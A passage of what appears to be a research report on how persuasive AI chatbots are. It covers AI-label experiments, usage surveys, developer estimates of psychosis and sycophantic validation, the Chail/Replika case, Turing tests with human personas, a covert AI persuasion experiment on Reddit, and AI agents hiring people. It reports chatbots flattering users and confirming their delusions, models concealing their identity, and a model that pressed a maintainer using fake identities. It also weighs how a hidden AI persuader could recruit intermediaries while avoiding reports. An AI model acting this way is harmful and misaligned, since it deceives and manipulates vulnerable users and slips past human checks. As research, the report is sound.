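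The result for need for cognition is surprising, because Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on it were the best at resisting persuasion. However, Jones and colleagues recorded whether people switched to the adviser's answer, while the Italian participants judged their own change of mind. People who enjoy thinking may notice and report small changes that others miss. They may also engage more with arguments about society and be more careful with logic puzzles.

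Two features of Talk2AI affect how far its results apply to ordinary users. Of the 2,545 people invited, 814 completed all four conversations, and people who dislike chatbots were probably more likely to drop out. In the first three rounds of each conversation, the website also offered ready-made replies that challenged the AI, such as asking whether it was sure. If Tomaino is right that arguing makes people harder to persuade, offering these replies may have reduced the AI's influence.

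The same conversations give a reason to doubt the machine heuristic. An automatic classifier found fallacious reasoning in about one in six contributions, both for the language models and for the humans. The classifier worked on machine translations from Italian, so the exact rate is uncertain, but these results don't suggest that the models reasoned more soundly than the people they talked to.

### Why the label helps in some experiments and not in others

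The table compares experiments that kept the messages or the chatbot the same and changed what people knew about the source.

| Experiment | Topic | Task | What the comparison group believed | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino and Jung | Everyday opinions | Conversation | Partner was another participant | More persuasion |
| Lu and colleagues | Policies, arguing against the reader's view | One message | A person wrote it | More openness |
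| Gallegos and colleagues | Policies few people felt strongly about | One message | A policy expert wrote it | No significant difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other rejected beliefs | Conversation | Partner was an "expert" | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Conversation | Partner was a student, journalist or trainee social worker | Less persuasion |
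| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Policies | Conversation | Nearly all recognised an AI | No difference |

The British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr doesn't conflict with the others, because its comparison group already knew the chatbot was an AI.

Differences in the task explain part of the remaining disagreement. Tomaino and Jung found no advantage for the AI when people could not reply, and participants in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues could not reply either. Lu and colleagues also used single messages, but they measured openness, which could rise without any change of opinion.

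Who the supposed human was may matter even more. The AI label helped when the alternative was an ordinary person but made no significant difference when it was an expert. People may see an ordinary person as an equal to argue with or a partisan to ignore. Experts, like machines, seem well informed, and people may think the two are about equally hard to persuade. This explanation was formed after seeing the results, and none of these experiments varied only the human's standing.

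The difference in topic could explain why Ballot and colleagues found the opposite of Tomaino and Jung, because people probably care more about vaccines than about the best time to exercise. People can also dismiss a machine on personal matters. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults considered dilemmas such as whether to forgive a cheating partner and got an AI's opinion. Agreement from the AI made them more confident in their choice, but disagreement did not significantly lower their confidence. Participants the AI disagreed with were more likely to see it as machine-like and less interested in using it for similar conversations. The report mentions no human adviser, so a friend who disagreed might have had no more influence.

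If the human's status does matter, a machine's advantage over a fellow survey participant is weak evidence of how it would compare with the leader of a closed movement. Committed followers did not treat their leader as an equal to argue with. They may have thought his views at least as fixed as any machine's, and so may already have argued with him as little as Tomaino and Jung's participants did with an AI.

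## Surveys and case reports of users who trust chatbots

Participants in the persuasion experiments talked to a chatbot that researchers had chosen, usually only once. In ordinary use, people pick their own chatbot, decide what to ask it and may come back every night for months. Surveys, developers' records and individual cases give some indication of the trust that develops under those conditions. None of these sources involves random assignment, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments. But they include people whom researchers would not recruit, some of them seriously ill.

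### What people say about AI and how they use it

The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey, run with the accounting firm KPMG, of over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It found that 66% intentionally used AI with some regularity, but only 46% were willing to trust it. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 20% (66 − 46) used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. The share could be much higher, because some people who trust AI may seldom use it.

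Use is therefore a poor measure of trust. Someone can ask a chatbot to draft a letter and then check every line.

Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) compared several large surveys from 2024 to 2026. Majorities in most countries thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but nervousness was growing. Southeast Asians were the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical. These are opinions about AI and the institutions that manage it, so they don't show whether a person would follow a chatbot's advice about, for example, leaving a partner.

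Questions about particular uses are more informative. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. According to The Next Web (2026), only 4% used them for companionship and 13% for news. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* shows that young adults seek emotional support from chatbots more often than older adults. They also ask for diet and fitness information more often (30% of those under 30, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over).

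In June 2026, Pew asked another 3,488 adults whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for support. For loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt and 19% said they do more to help, according to *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* in Becker's Behavioral Health. For depression, the figures were 36% and 17%. Pew Research Center reports that 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness.

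The figures don't show that young people rely on something they believe is harmful. The fifth of young adults who get emotional support from chatbots could all be among the 51% who did not say that chatbots hurt lonely people. A user may also think that chatbots are bad for lonely people in general but good for her.

Surveys are too small to tell us much about the most trusting users. In a sample of 5,119, 4% is about 205 people. If one in a hundred of those treated a chatbot as the final authority on how to live, the survey would include about two such people. Developers have records of far more conversations, and two developers have published estimates.

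### OpenAI's estimates of psychosis, mania and attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations, and mania is a state of extreme energy and elation or irritability. The paper also estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which concerns OpenAI when it comes at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

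Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, cited the first estimate alongside a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Of that total, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

These counts could be far off because the conditions are so rare. OpenAI says that a system sensitive enough to find most of the relevant conversations will also flag some harmless ones. The following invented figures show how much this can matter.

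Suppose that 240,000 of the 800 million users (0.03%) really have symptoms, and that the system finds 80% of them, or 192,000, but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, or about 400,000. It would then flag about 592,000 people, or 0.07% of all users, and two-thirds of them would have no symptoms. The system could also undercount, since it can't detect symptoms that people never mention. OpenAI did not publish the system's error rates with these estimates, so outsiders can't correct the figures.

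OpenAI also estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, so about 1.8 million a week would contain such signs. That averages roughly three for each of 560,000 users. The average is imprecise because OpenAI rounded its percentages and the message total is from three months earlier. A small number of people may also send hundreds of these messages while most send one.

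OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are ill. Even a perfect count of users with symptoms therefore wouldn't measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed. To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have had symptoms without it.

The estimates are also a year old, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods and users change. It published them when it announced a GPT-5 update, which it said had reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. That figure describes the model's replies, so the number of users with symptoms may not have fallen at the same rate.

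### Conversations in which users hand over judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how far people let an AI replace their own judgement. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

The researchers consider a person disempowered if an interaction makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to make value judgements that are not really theirs, or leads them to act against their values. Because a single transcript rarely shows what someone values, the researchers looked mainly for "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes.

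A small language model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. A conversation counted as severe for "reality distortion" if, for example, the AI confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. The researchers worked from machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations to protect privacy.

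Severe potential for reality distortion occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic reports that severe potential for distortion was rarer for value judgements (1 in 2,100) and actions (1 in 6,000).

About 720 conversations (0.048%) contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, a tenth as many as the 7,200 with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. Some of these users ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most continued to hold the belief. The researchers think their figure is a lower bound, because people may act on a belief without returning to tell the chatbot.

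The most common cause was sycophantic validation. Users typically brought a suspicion or a claim about themselves, asked Claude whether they were right, received an emphatic yes and built on it. Anthropic concludes that users gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along instead of redirecting them.

This limits what the study can show about a persuader with its own agenda. It is evidence that a chatbot can strengthen beliefs people already hold, sometimes enough for them to act. But a leader like Jim Jones also had to move his followers towards things they had not wanted when they joined. Sharma and colleagues' data can't show whether a chatbot that had gained users' trust by agreeing with them could then move them towards things they had not wanted before.

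Users seemed to like being agreed with. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more favourable ratings than average. People who had sent messages the AI wrote for them often regretted it and gave lower ratings, but those who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average. User satisfaction is therefore little protection against this kind of influence.

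### Who treats the chatbot as an authority

Sharma and colleagues also recorded "authority projection", in which users place the AI's judgement above their own. The severe form, in which a user explicitly submits to the AI or treats it as a ruler or divinity, occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Of the conversations that the researchers grouped by role, 539 showed moderate or severe authority projection. The AI's most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. Other users addressed it as an owner or master, a divinity, a parent or a romantic partner.

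The expert role fits the machine heuristic, since people may expect a machine to be accurate and impartial. Roles such as "husband" or "goddess" fit it badly because they don't imply neutrality. The study had no human advisers for comparison, so it can't show whether users deferred to Claude more than they would have to an equally available and agreeable person.

Users showed signs of having acted on a distortion more often when they projected authority onto the AI or were attached to it. Trust may have led them to act, but people in a crisis may also be more likely both to cling to an adviser and to act rashly.

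In about a quarter of the conversations in which users relied heavily on the AI, the user's other sources of support appeared to have collapsed. Most heavily reliant users had some support from other people, and the chatbot filled the gaps.

Some of the apparent submission was not sincere. The conversations included role-play, and in 15 to 20 instances a phrase such as "my master" appeared in computer code or the AI's replies. In the second most common role, users ordered the AI to address *them* as master, the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

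The ratings are also uncertain. In over 95% of a test set, Claude's rating was within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, but moderate and severe are only one step apart. Moderate potential for reality distortion was about five times as common as severe potential, so if Claude overrated one moderate conversation in ten, more than a third of the conversations it rated severe would really be moderate. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The published 95% interval for adopted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts for sampling error but not for these mistakes.

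The table applies the published rates to stated numbers of users and conversations. Sharma and colleagues chose 100 million conversations a day as a round figure for a large chatbot.

| What was measured | Published rate | Base | Implied count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% of users | 800 million users a week | 560,000 people a week |
| Potentially heightened attachment (OpenAI) | 0.15% of users | 800 million users a week | 1.2 million people a week |
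| Severe potential for reality distortion (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% of conversations | 100 million conversations a day | 76,000 conversations a day |
| Signs of an adopted distorted belief (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.048% of conversations | 100 million conversations a day | 48,000 conversations a day |
| Severe authority projection (Sharma and colleagues) | 1 in 3,900 conversations | 100 million conversations a day | 26,000 conversations a day |

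The first two rows are counts of people, and the others are counts of conversations. One person could have many of these conversations, so 48,000 a day does not mean 48,000 new believers.

The rates from Claude may also not apply to other products. About 40% of its conversations involved software development, where disempowerment potential was below 1%, compared with around 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A companion app, where most conversations are personal, would probably have higher rates.

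Ratings data suggest that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to changes in the models, in the users or in the kinds of conversation people chose to rate.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. For just over three weeks he had been exchanging messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika.

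Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, set out the messages, Chail's journal and the evidence of three psychiatrists. The dates matter most for judging the chatbot's part:

- Early 2021: Chail planned the killing, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre in Amritsar, by his own later account.
- February to April: he applied for police and military jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family.
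- 9 November: he bought the crossbow.
- 2 December: he joined Replika.

The chatbot therefore gave him neither the idea nor the weapon. It could still have affected whether he went through with the plan.

Chail knew that Sarai was software. On 18 December he suggested that it loved him only because of its programming, and it replied that it was an AI and "a robot through and through". He asked whether its love had ever been real, and the next day it told him that its love was real.

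After his arrest, Chail told doctors that he thought the app could be an angel. He believed that Sarai was the same being as a female voice he had first heard as a child. Hilliard found that Chail had a delusional belief that he was communicating through the chatbot with an entity he would be reunited with after death.

Sarai's authority came from the angel Chail thought he could reach through it. Being a machine does not seem to have given it any extra authority. Chail never treated it as a neutral source of facts, and he doubted its love because it was programmed. Someone who knows from an AI label that software is producing the words can still believe that another being is speaking through the software.

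Chail was also ill and isolated. His twin sister had left for university, his grandmother had died, and he was depressed. Two psychiatrists who had treated him at Broadmoor, a secure hospital, thought he had been psychotic. A third, Professor Blackwood, who appeared for the prosecution, disagreed and thought Chail could still recognise that he was talking to an AI. Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by the day of the offence and had become so in September at the earliest, by which time he was already planning to kill the Queen.

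Blackwood nevertheless thought that the chatbot's supportive programming might have reinforced Chail's intentions. Dr Brown, a Broadmoor psychiatrist, considered him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. When Chail asked on 22 December whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, Sarai reassured him that it would be all right. Chail later said that the prospect of joining Sarai after death had been quite a big motivation.

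The chatbot also discouraged him. On 11 December, when Chail said that he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he had remembered this inside the castle grounds and decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that Chail abandoned the plan for this reason. The account is Chail's own, given two months after his arrest, but it is the most direct evidence in the case that the chatbot changed what he did, in this instance by helping to stop the attack.

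Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning with hospital treatment. The case shows that a remote companion's words could matter to someone at the moment of acting, and that the same companion could encourage opposite courses of action within a few days. It doesn't show how a more persuasive chatbot would have affected Chail, because Replika in 2021 was much less capable than current chatbots.

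### Delusions in clinical reports

Doctors have begun to publish cases of patients whose delusions involved a chatbot. The cases differ in whether the illness or the intensive use of the chatbot came first.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a "mission". Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved only a little, and his parents reported that he was becoming more secretive. By then he was spending most evenings alone with an AI.

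He was diagnosed before this heavy use began, so his evenings with the chatbot can't have started the illness, though they could have prolonged it. But social withdrawal had been one of his first symptoms, so spending evenings alone with a chatbot may have been a sign that the treatment wasn't working rather than the reason it wasn't.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drugs caused his mania, so they are a clear alternative explanation for his delusions, but the chatbot appeared to confirm those delusions and contradict medical advice. The doctors had excerpts from the conversations, so they did not have to rely only on his memory.

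A chatbot that contradicts a doctor acts as a rival expert, whatever the patient thinks it is. Being a machine may make it more persuasive if the patient thinks it has read all the medical literature and has no stake in his treatment. A single case can't show whether he would have taken the same words less seriously from a friend.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. She had started using a chatbot well before the crisis, and her parents found thousands of messages going back three months. She had asked about past lives and ancestral practices, and the replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The chatbot had also told her, falsely, that someone she had a crush on returned her feelings.

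The girl seems to have used the chatbot as an oracle, asking it things that no ordinary acquaintance could claim to know. Such answers could carry more authority coming from a machine, because users may assume it has information that people lack.

The match between the conversations and her delusions suggests a link. However, she had not slept for a week and had cold symptoms, a slight fever, a fast heartbeat and periods of confusion, so doctors investigated her physical health extensively. Three months is also long enough for the early stages of an illness to have influenced what she asked.

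New technology has appeared in delusions for more than a century. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, people with psychosis have said that satellites, websites and messaging apps were manipulating them. A delusion about a chatbot may therefore be an old illness with a new subject. But unlike a satellite, a chatbot can reply, and its replies can agree with a delusion and add detail to it.

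Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose, provisionally, that delusional thinking develops when a vulnerable person's way of using a chatbot combines with the chatbot's tendency to flatter and make things up. If they are right, delusions could develop even in a user who doesn't believe that machines are especially trustworthy. A human companion who flattered and made things up might have a similar effect, given as many hours with the person.

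These case reports can't establish how often chatbots contribute to psychosis. Doctors write up unusual cases, and nobody knows how many similar patients they did not describe or how many vulnerable people used chatbots without getting worse. The reports also can't settle whether a chatbot caused a patient's psychosis, because nobody can observe the same patient without the chatbot. Researchers could learn more by recording people's symptoms before they begin using chatbots heavily, then comparing their symptoms over time with those of similar people who use chatbots less.

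### Spiritual authority without a congregation

Sharma and colleagues' data include at least two forms of spiritual chatbot use. In one, the user defers to the AI. Some users addressed Claude as "Lord" or "goddess", and others accepted its tarot readings, astrology and spiritual diagnoses as guidance on how to live. The researchers found spiritual titles in only some of the 539 conversations they grouped by role, so explicit worship occurred in well under 1 in 2,800 conversations in the whole sample.

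In the other form, the user claims the spiritual status. People told Claude that they were prophets, shamans, chosen ones or God, and it confirmed these claims at length. They built on each confirmation with more elaborate stories about themselves.

In this second form, the user resembles the leader of a closed movement and the chatbot resembles a follower. Jones and Applewhite claimed special insight, but their movements could not exist until other people believed them. A would-be prophet with a chatbot gets agreement from the first conversation. Someone who might have given up when nobody agreed could continue for longer, which would matter if more attempts led to more movements. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users over time, so their study can't show whether any users attracted human followers.

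A chatbot can supply some of the repetition found in ritual. Some users addressed the AI by the same title through more than a hundred exchanges and asked its permission for routine decisions. Others treated it as a spouse, marked anniversaries and wrote "memory files" so the relationship would continue from one conversation to the next.

Members of closed movements acted as an audience for one another. A user who talks privately with a chatbot has no such audience, so if she gives up a relationship because of what it wrote, no fellow believer sees her do it. Under the three-part test, private use could replace some of a leader's personal attention but not the congregation.

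Online groups of users, like the one in the commune example, could provide the missing audience. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so a user who belonged to such a group would look much the same as one who didn't. Some users were preparing public announcements, which suggests that they wanted others to know what they believed, but the data don't record whether anyone responded.

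To find out whether such groups replace ritual, researchers could compare their members with equally devoted users who have no group, and see who keeps the belief longer and gives up more for it. The most committed users are probably the most likely to join, so researchers would have to account for that. The kind of participation would matter too, because posting a declaration of faith requires almost no sacrifice. By Henrich's account, it should therefore persuade other members less than seeing someone they know give up a job or a home.

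## Concealed machine identity and human intermediaries

A chatbot has no human identity or body, but it can claim to be a person and get people to act for it. If we estimate its persuasiveness from evidence on human persuaders, we should lower that estimate less for the missing identity and body the better these substitutes work.

### Passing as human in writing

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the human. Before 2025, tests of modern language models often used a simpler version in which the judge talked to only one partner. Jones and Bergen first released results for the two-partner version in 2025, and added a longer test before the work appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

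For the original tests in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. Judges had up to five minutes to question a human and a machine in separate windows of a split screen. Some models had only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

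| Machine | Length of test | Share of verdicts that picked the machine as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
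| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over a real person as the human more than half of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The real people were given no persona, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that these people might have done as well as the model with one.

The 73% figure for GPT-4.5 comes from judges who knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it. Someone who chats with a stranger online has no such warning, but also has no second conversation with a real human for comparison, so the figure doesn't measure how often people would mistake GPT-4.5 for a human in ordinary life.

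Most judges made small talk, which gave them little useful evidence. Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did either. Knowing about language models or frequently using chatbots did not consistently improve their accuracy.

The models' need for a persona might seem to support the argument that an AI can't hide its identity unless somebody designs the disguise. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

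A newer experiment weakens this argument. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave a model the same description of the test that the human participants received and had it write its own instructions for passing as human. ChatGPT 5.2 then followed these instructions in 36 games in Finnish. At the end, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and three were undecided. The researchers had expected the judges to do better, because models learn from far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the formal language. Judges who relied on language style, often treating slang as a sign of a human, were wrong more often than right.

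The Finnish test was small, and the model passed because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Segersven and Henttonen scored accuracy as correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, divided by the total, and got 0.03. Their published figures give a 95% interval of about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about twice as often as wrong, so the test can't rule out a fairly useful ability to detect the machine.

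A machine may also be less able to pass as a member of a particular group. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A persuader that claimed years of experience in a close-knit community could fail the same way.

Concealment in live chat may also make an AI less persuasive, because to seem human it may have to leave out much of the information that persuades people. Jones and Bergen delayed the models' replies and limited messages to 300 characters, while Segersven and Henttonen told their model to write about as much as the human did. In the debater experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its lead when it had to write at human length and speed. The trade-off is weaker in e-mails and forum posts, because people also write at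 length there and readers can't see how long the writing took.

Software can sometimes detect machines that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of dialogues and asked which one was between two humans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right in about 78% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But a user with a single suspicious conversation has no second dialogue to compare it with, and a detector with that error rate would also mistake many real people for machines.

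None of these tests lasted for months. A persuader that seeks lasting commitment would have to keep its invented life story consistent, and the other person would probably want to talk by phone or meet at some point.

### Voices, faces and invented crowds

Speech has been harder for machines to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to short recorded conversations and judged whether one of the speakers was human. They judged the nine speech systems to be human in 7% to 31% of trials, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm and intonation were flat and they lacked breaths and hesitations.

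The researchers had collected these judgements by September 2025, when systems such as GPT-4o were already old, so current voices may do better. Synthetic voices reading prepared dialogues seemed more human than most of the systems that had to converse, which suggests that a machine passes as human more easily when a person has planned what it will say.

People planned the best-known fraud of this type. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Their faces and voices were synthetic. The employee then transferred about HK$200 million, roughly US$25 million, to accounts the fraudsters controlled.

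This case shows that synthetic media can give a remote persuader the apparent presence of a particular, trusted person. The fake colleagues may also have made the request seem normal, as companions did in Milgram's laboratory. Human criminals chose the target and ran the scheme, so the case doesn't show that an AI could have organised the fraud. The fraud also depended on the employee's false belief about who was speaking, which the employee could have checked by calling the real officer on a known number.

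An AI could also invent a crowd in writing. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real social media discussions from ones written entirely by a model posing as several users. They found this harder when the model was Llama 3 70B than when it was GPT-4o. A persuader could use such a discussion to make its views look popular. Unlike the AI companion Yuu, which participants knew was an agent, the invented users could claim to have given up jobs or friends for the cause. Readers might believe these claims but could not watch anyone make the sacrifices.

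### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Turing tests show whether people mistake a machine for a human, but not whether the mistake makes them easier to persuade. Researchers at the University of Zurich studied persuasion by concealed AI on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it.

Over about four months, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments, according to The Decoder. A user who posts an opinion can award a "delta" to a comment that changed or significantly challenged it. The AI accounts received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. In a preliminary write-up, the researchers claimed that their success rate was several times that of human commenters.

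The people in the experiment did not know about it and had not agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The community's rules banned AI-generated comments.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The moderators answered that the researchers had never asked them, and had manipulated members instead of observing them. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented.

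The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially defended publication, arguing that the project produced important insights at minimal risk. It later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Even without the ethical faults, the figures would be weak evidence. A delta takes almost no effort to give, and people may award one for a good challenge to a view they still hold. The researchers did not follow up to check whether opinions had changed. Everyone who posted had invited counterarguments, so they were probably easier to persuade than people who had not.

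The comparison with human commenters is weak too. Ordinary users choose discussions that interest them and decide how much effort to put in. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters, so the two groups may have answered different kinds of posts.

Every AI account hid that it was an AI. With no disclosed AI accounts for comparison, there is no way to tell how many of the 137 deltas depended on passing as human. The invented biographies probably mattered in at least some discussions, because readers would have treated a survivor's story as testimony.

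The experiment is better evidence that AI-written comments can go unchallenged in an active community. Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025) reports that no member flagged the accounts. However, some readers may have been suspicious without saying so, and human researchers had reviewed the comments before they were posted.

### Paying people to act

A persuader without a body can work through people who share its cause, as the leaders of closed movements did through their followers. It can also deceive people into acting, as in the police-hoax calls and the Arup fraud. Or it can pay them, which requires neither belief nor deception.

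AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets them hire people directly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that hires someone gains all of that person's physical capabilities, such as driving or meeting another person. However, the agent can use those capabilities only for tasks the worker agrees to do.

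Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 listings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker. In one listing, an account called "Clawdia" asked for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account had workers phone organisations and send the answers to an automated system.

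Software posted 99 of the listings through channels meant for programs. Mehta and Deshkumar stress that this doesn't prove an AI was acting on its own, because a person can also use those channels. Some accounts posted listings less than a minute apart, which suggests automation but doesn't show who set the goal.

The median listing on the website attracted 29 applications, yet requesters had filled very few of the 12,049 places on offer. Mehta and Deshkumar give the share as 0.8%, although another count in the paper, of 295 filled places, implies 2.4%. Most listings allowed remote work, so they didn't provide physical presence. The data cover the site's first two weeks, and the site may have changed considerably since.

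Workers had no reliable way to tell who was employing them. The site labeled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the program channels. Workers also saw only their own task, not its purpose, so someone could photograph a building for $10 without knowing why the client wanted the picture. In Milgram's experiments, too, people were more likely to continue when someone else pressed the shock switch.

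An AI could therefore pay someone to run a single errand that requires physical presence. Payment is a much poorer substitute for what the Unification Church missionary did when she moved in with her converts, because a worker hired for an hour has no personal bond with the target and doesn't show belief through sacrifice. An AI could pay someone to visit a follower every week, but it would need money, and the visitor would have plenty of time to wonder about the job.

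A paid visitor would also give the persuader a human identity. The follower would meet a real person, who might believe that the client was human. Testing the machine's writing or voice would not uncover the deception.

### What disclosure law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the article does not prescribe a design for the notice. They add that separate EU rules require political advertisements to name their sponsors but do not cover chatbots.

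California has had a narrower law since July 2019. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying or selling something, or to influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. The law would not cover a bot that concealed its identity to recruit people into a religious movement unless it also tried to sell them something or affect their vote.

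These laws mainly change what honest companies do. A fraudster already risking prison for theft has little reason to obey a labelling rule, and can run a freely available model on their own computer, where no company adds a notice. The Zurich researchers, though not criminals, also broke a clear rule against AI comments because disclosure would have defeated their purpose.

Even a company that obeys the law can't guarantee that everyone who reads its system's words knows a machine wrote them. Suppose a user asks a clearly labelled chatbot for a letter urging his sister to join his group, and sends it under his own name. The chatbot's provider has told the user that he is dealing with a machine, but his sister sees only a letter from her brother. An agent might also be labelled as an AI in its developer's app and then open an unlabelled account elsewhere.

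Estimates of AI's influence should therefore not assume that people always know they are dealing with a machine. That assumption is reasonable when someone opens a well-known chatbot, but much less so when they receive an unsolicited message. The disclosure experiments showed that telling people what they already know barely changes a chatbot's influence, so the law may matter most when people don't know, which is also when it is hardest to enforce.

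### Intermediaries who refuse or report

A persuader that needs intermediaries has to find them, and any of them may refuse, do the job badly or go to the police. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* described a model that used fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve code, but the maintainer refused.

Refusals and reports have different consequences. Someone who ignores a message costs the persuader very little, while someone who reports it may end the whole plan. Let a be the chance that a person agrees to help and c the chance that the person reports the approach. Everyone else ignores it. If the persuader approaches people one at a time and the first report ends the plan, the chance of recruiting k helpers before that happens is:

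(a ÷ (a + c))^k

The people who ignore the message don't appear in the formula. With invented values of 5% for a and 1% for c, the chance of finding one helper before the first report is 83%. It falls to 40% for five helpers and 16% for ten. A low success rate therefore does little to prevent a plan that needs one helper, but even rare reports seriously hinder a plan that needs many. This supports the objection mainly for organised harm.

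The formula assumes that people act independently and that somebody takes the first report seriously, and either assumption could be wrong. The police-hoax call in Kentucky succeeded even though a cook had objected and the company's lawyers knew about earlier hoaxes. Deception also makes reports less likely, because people who think a request is legitimate have nothing to report. But it can make an eventual report more damaging if a helper who discovers the truth has kept the messages.

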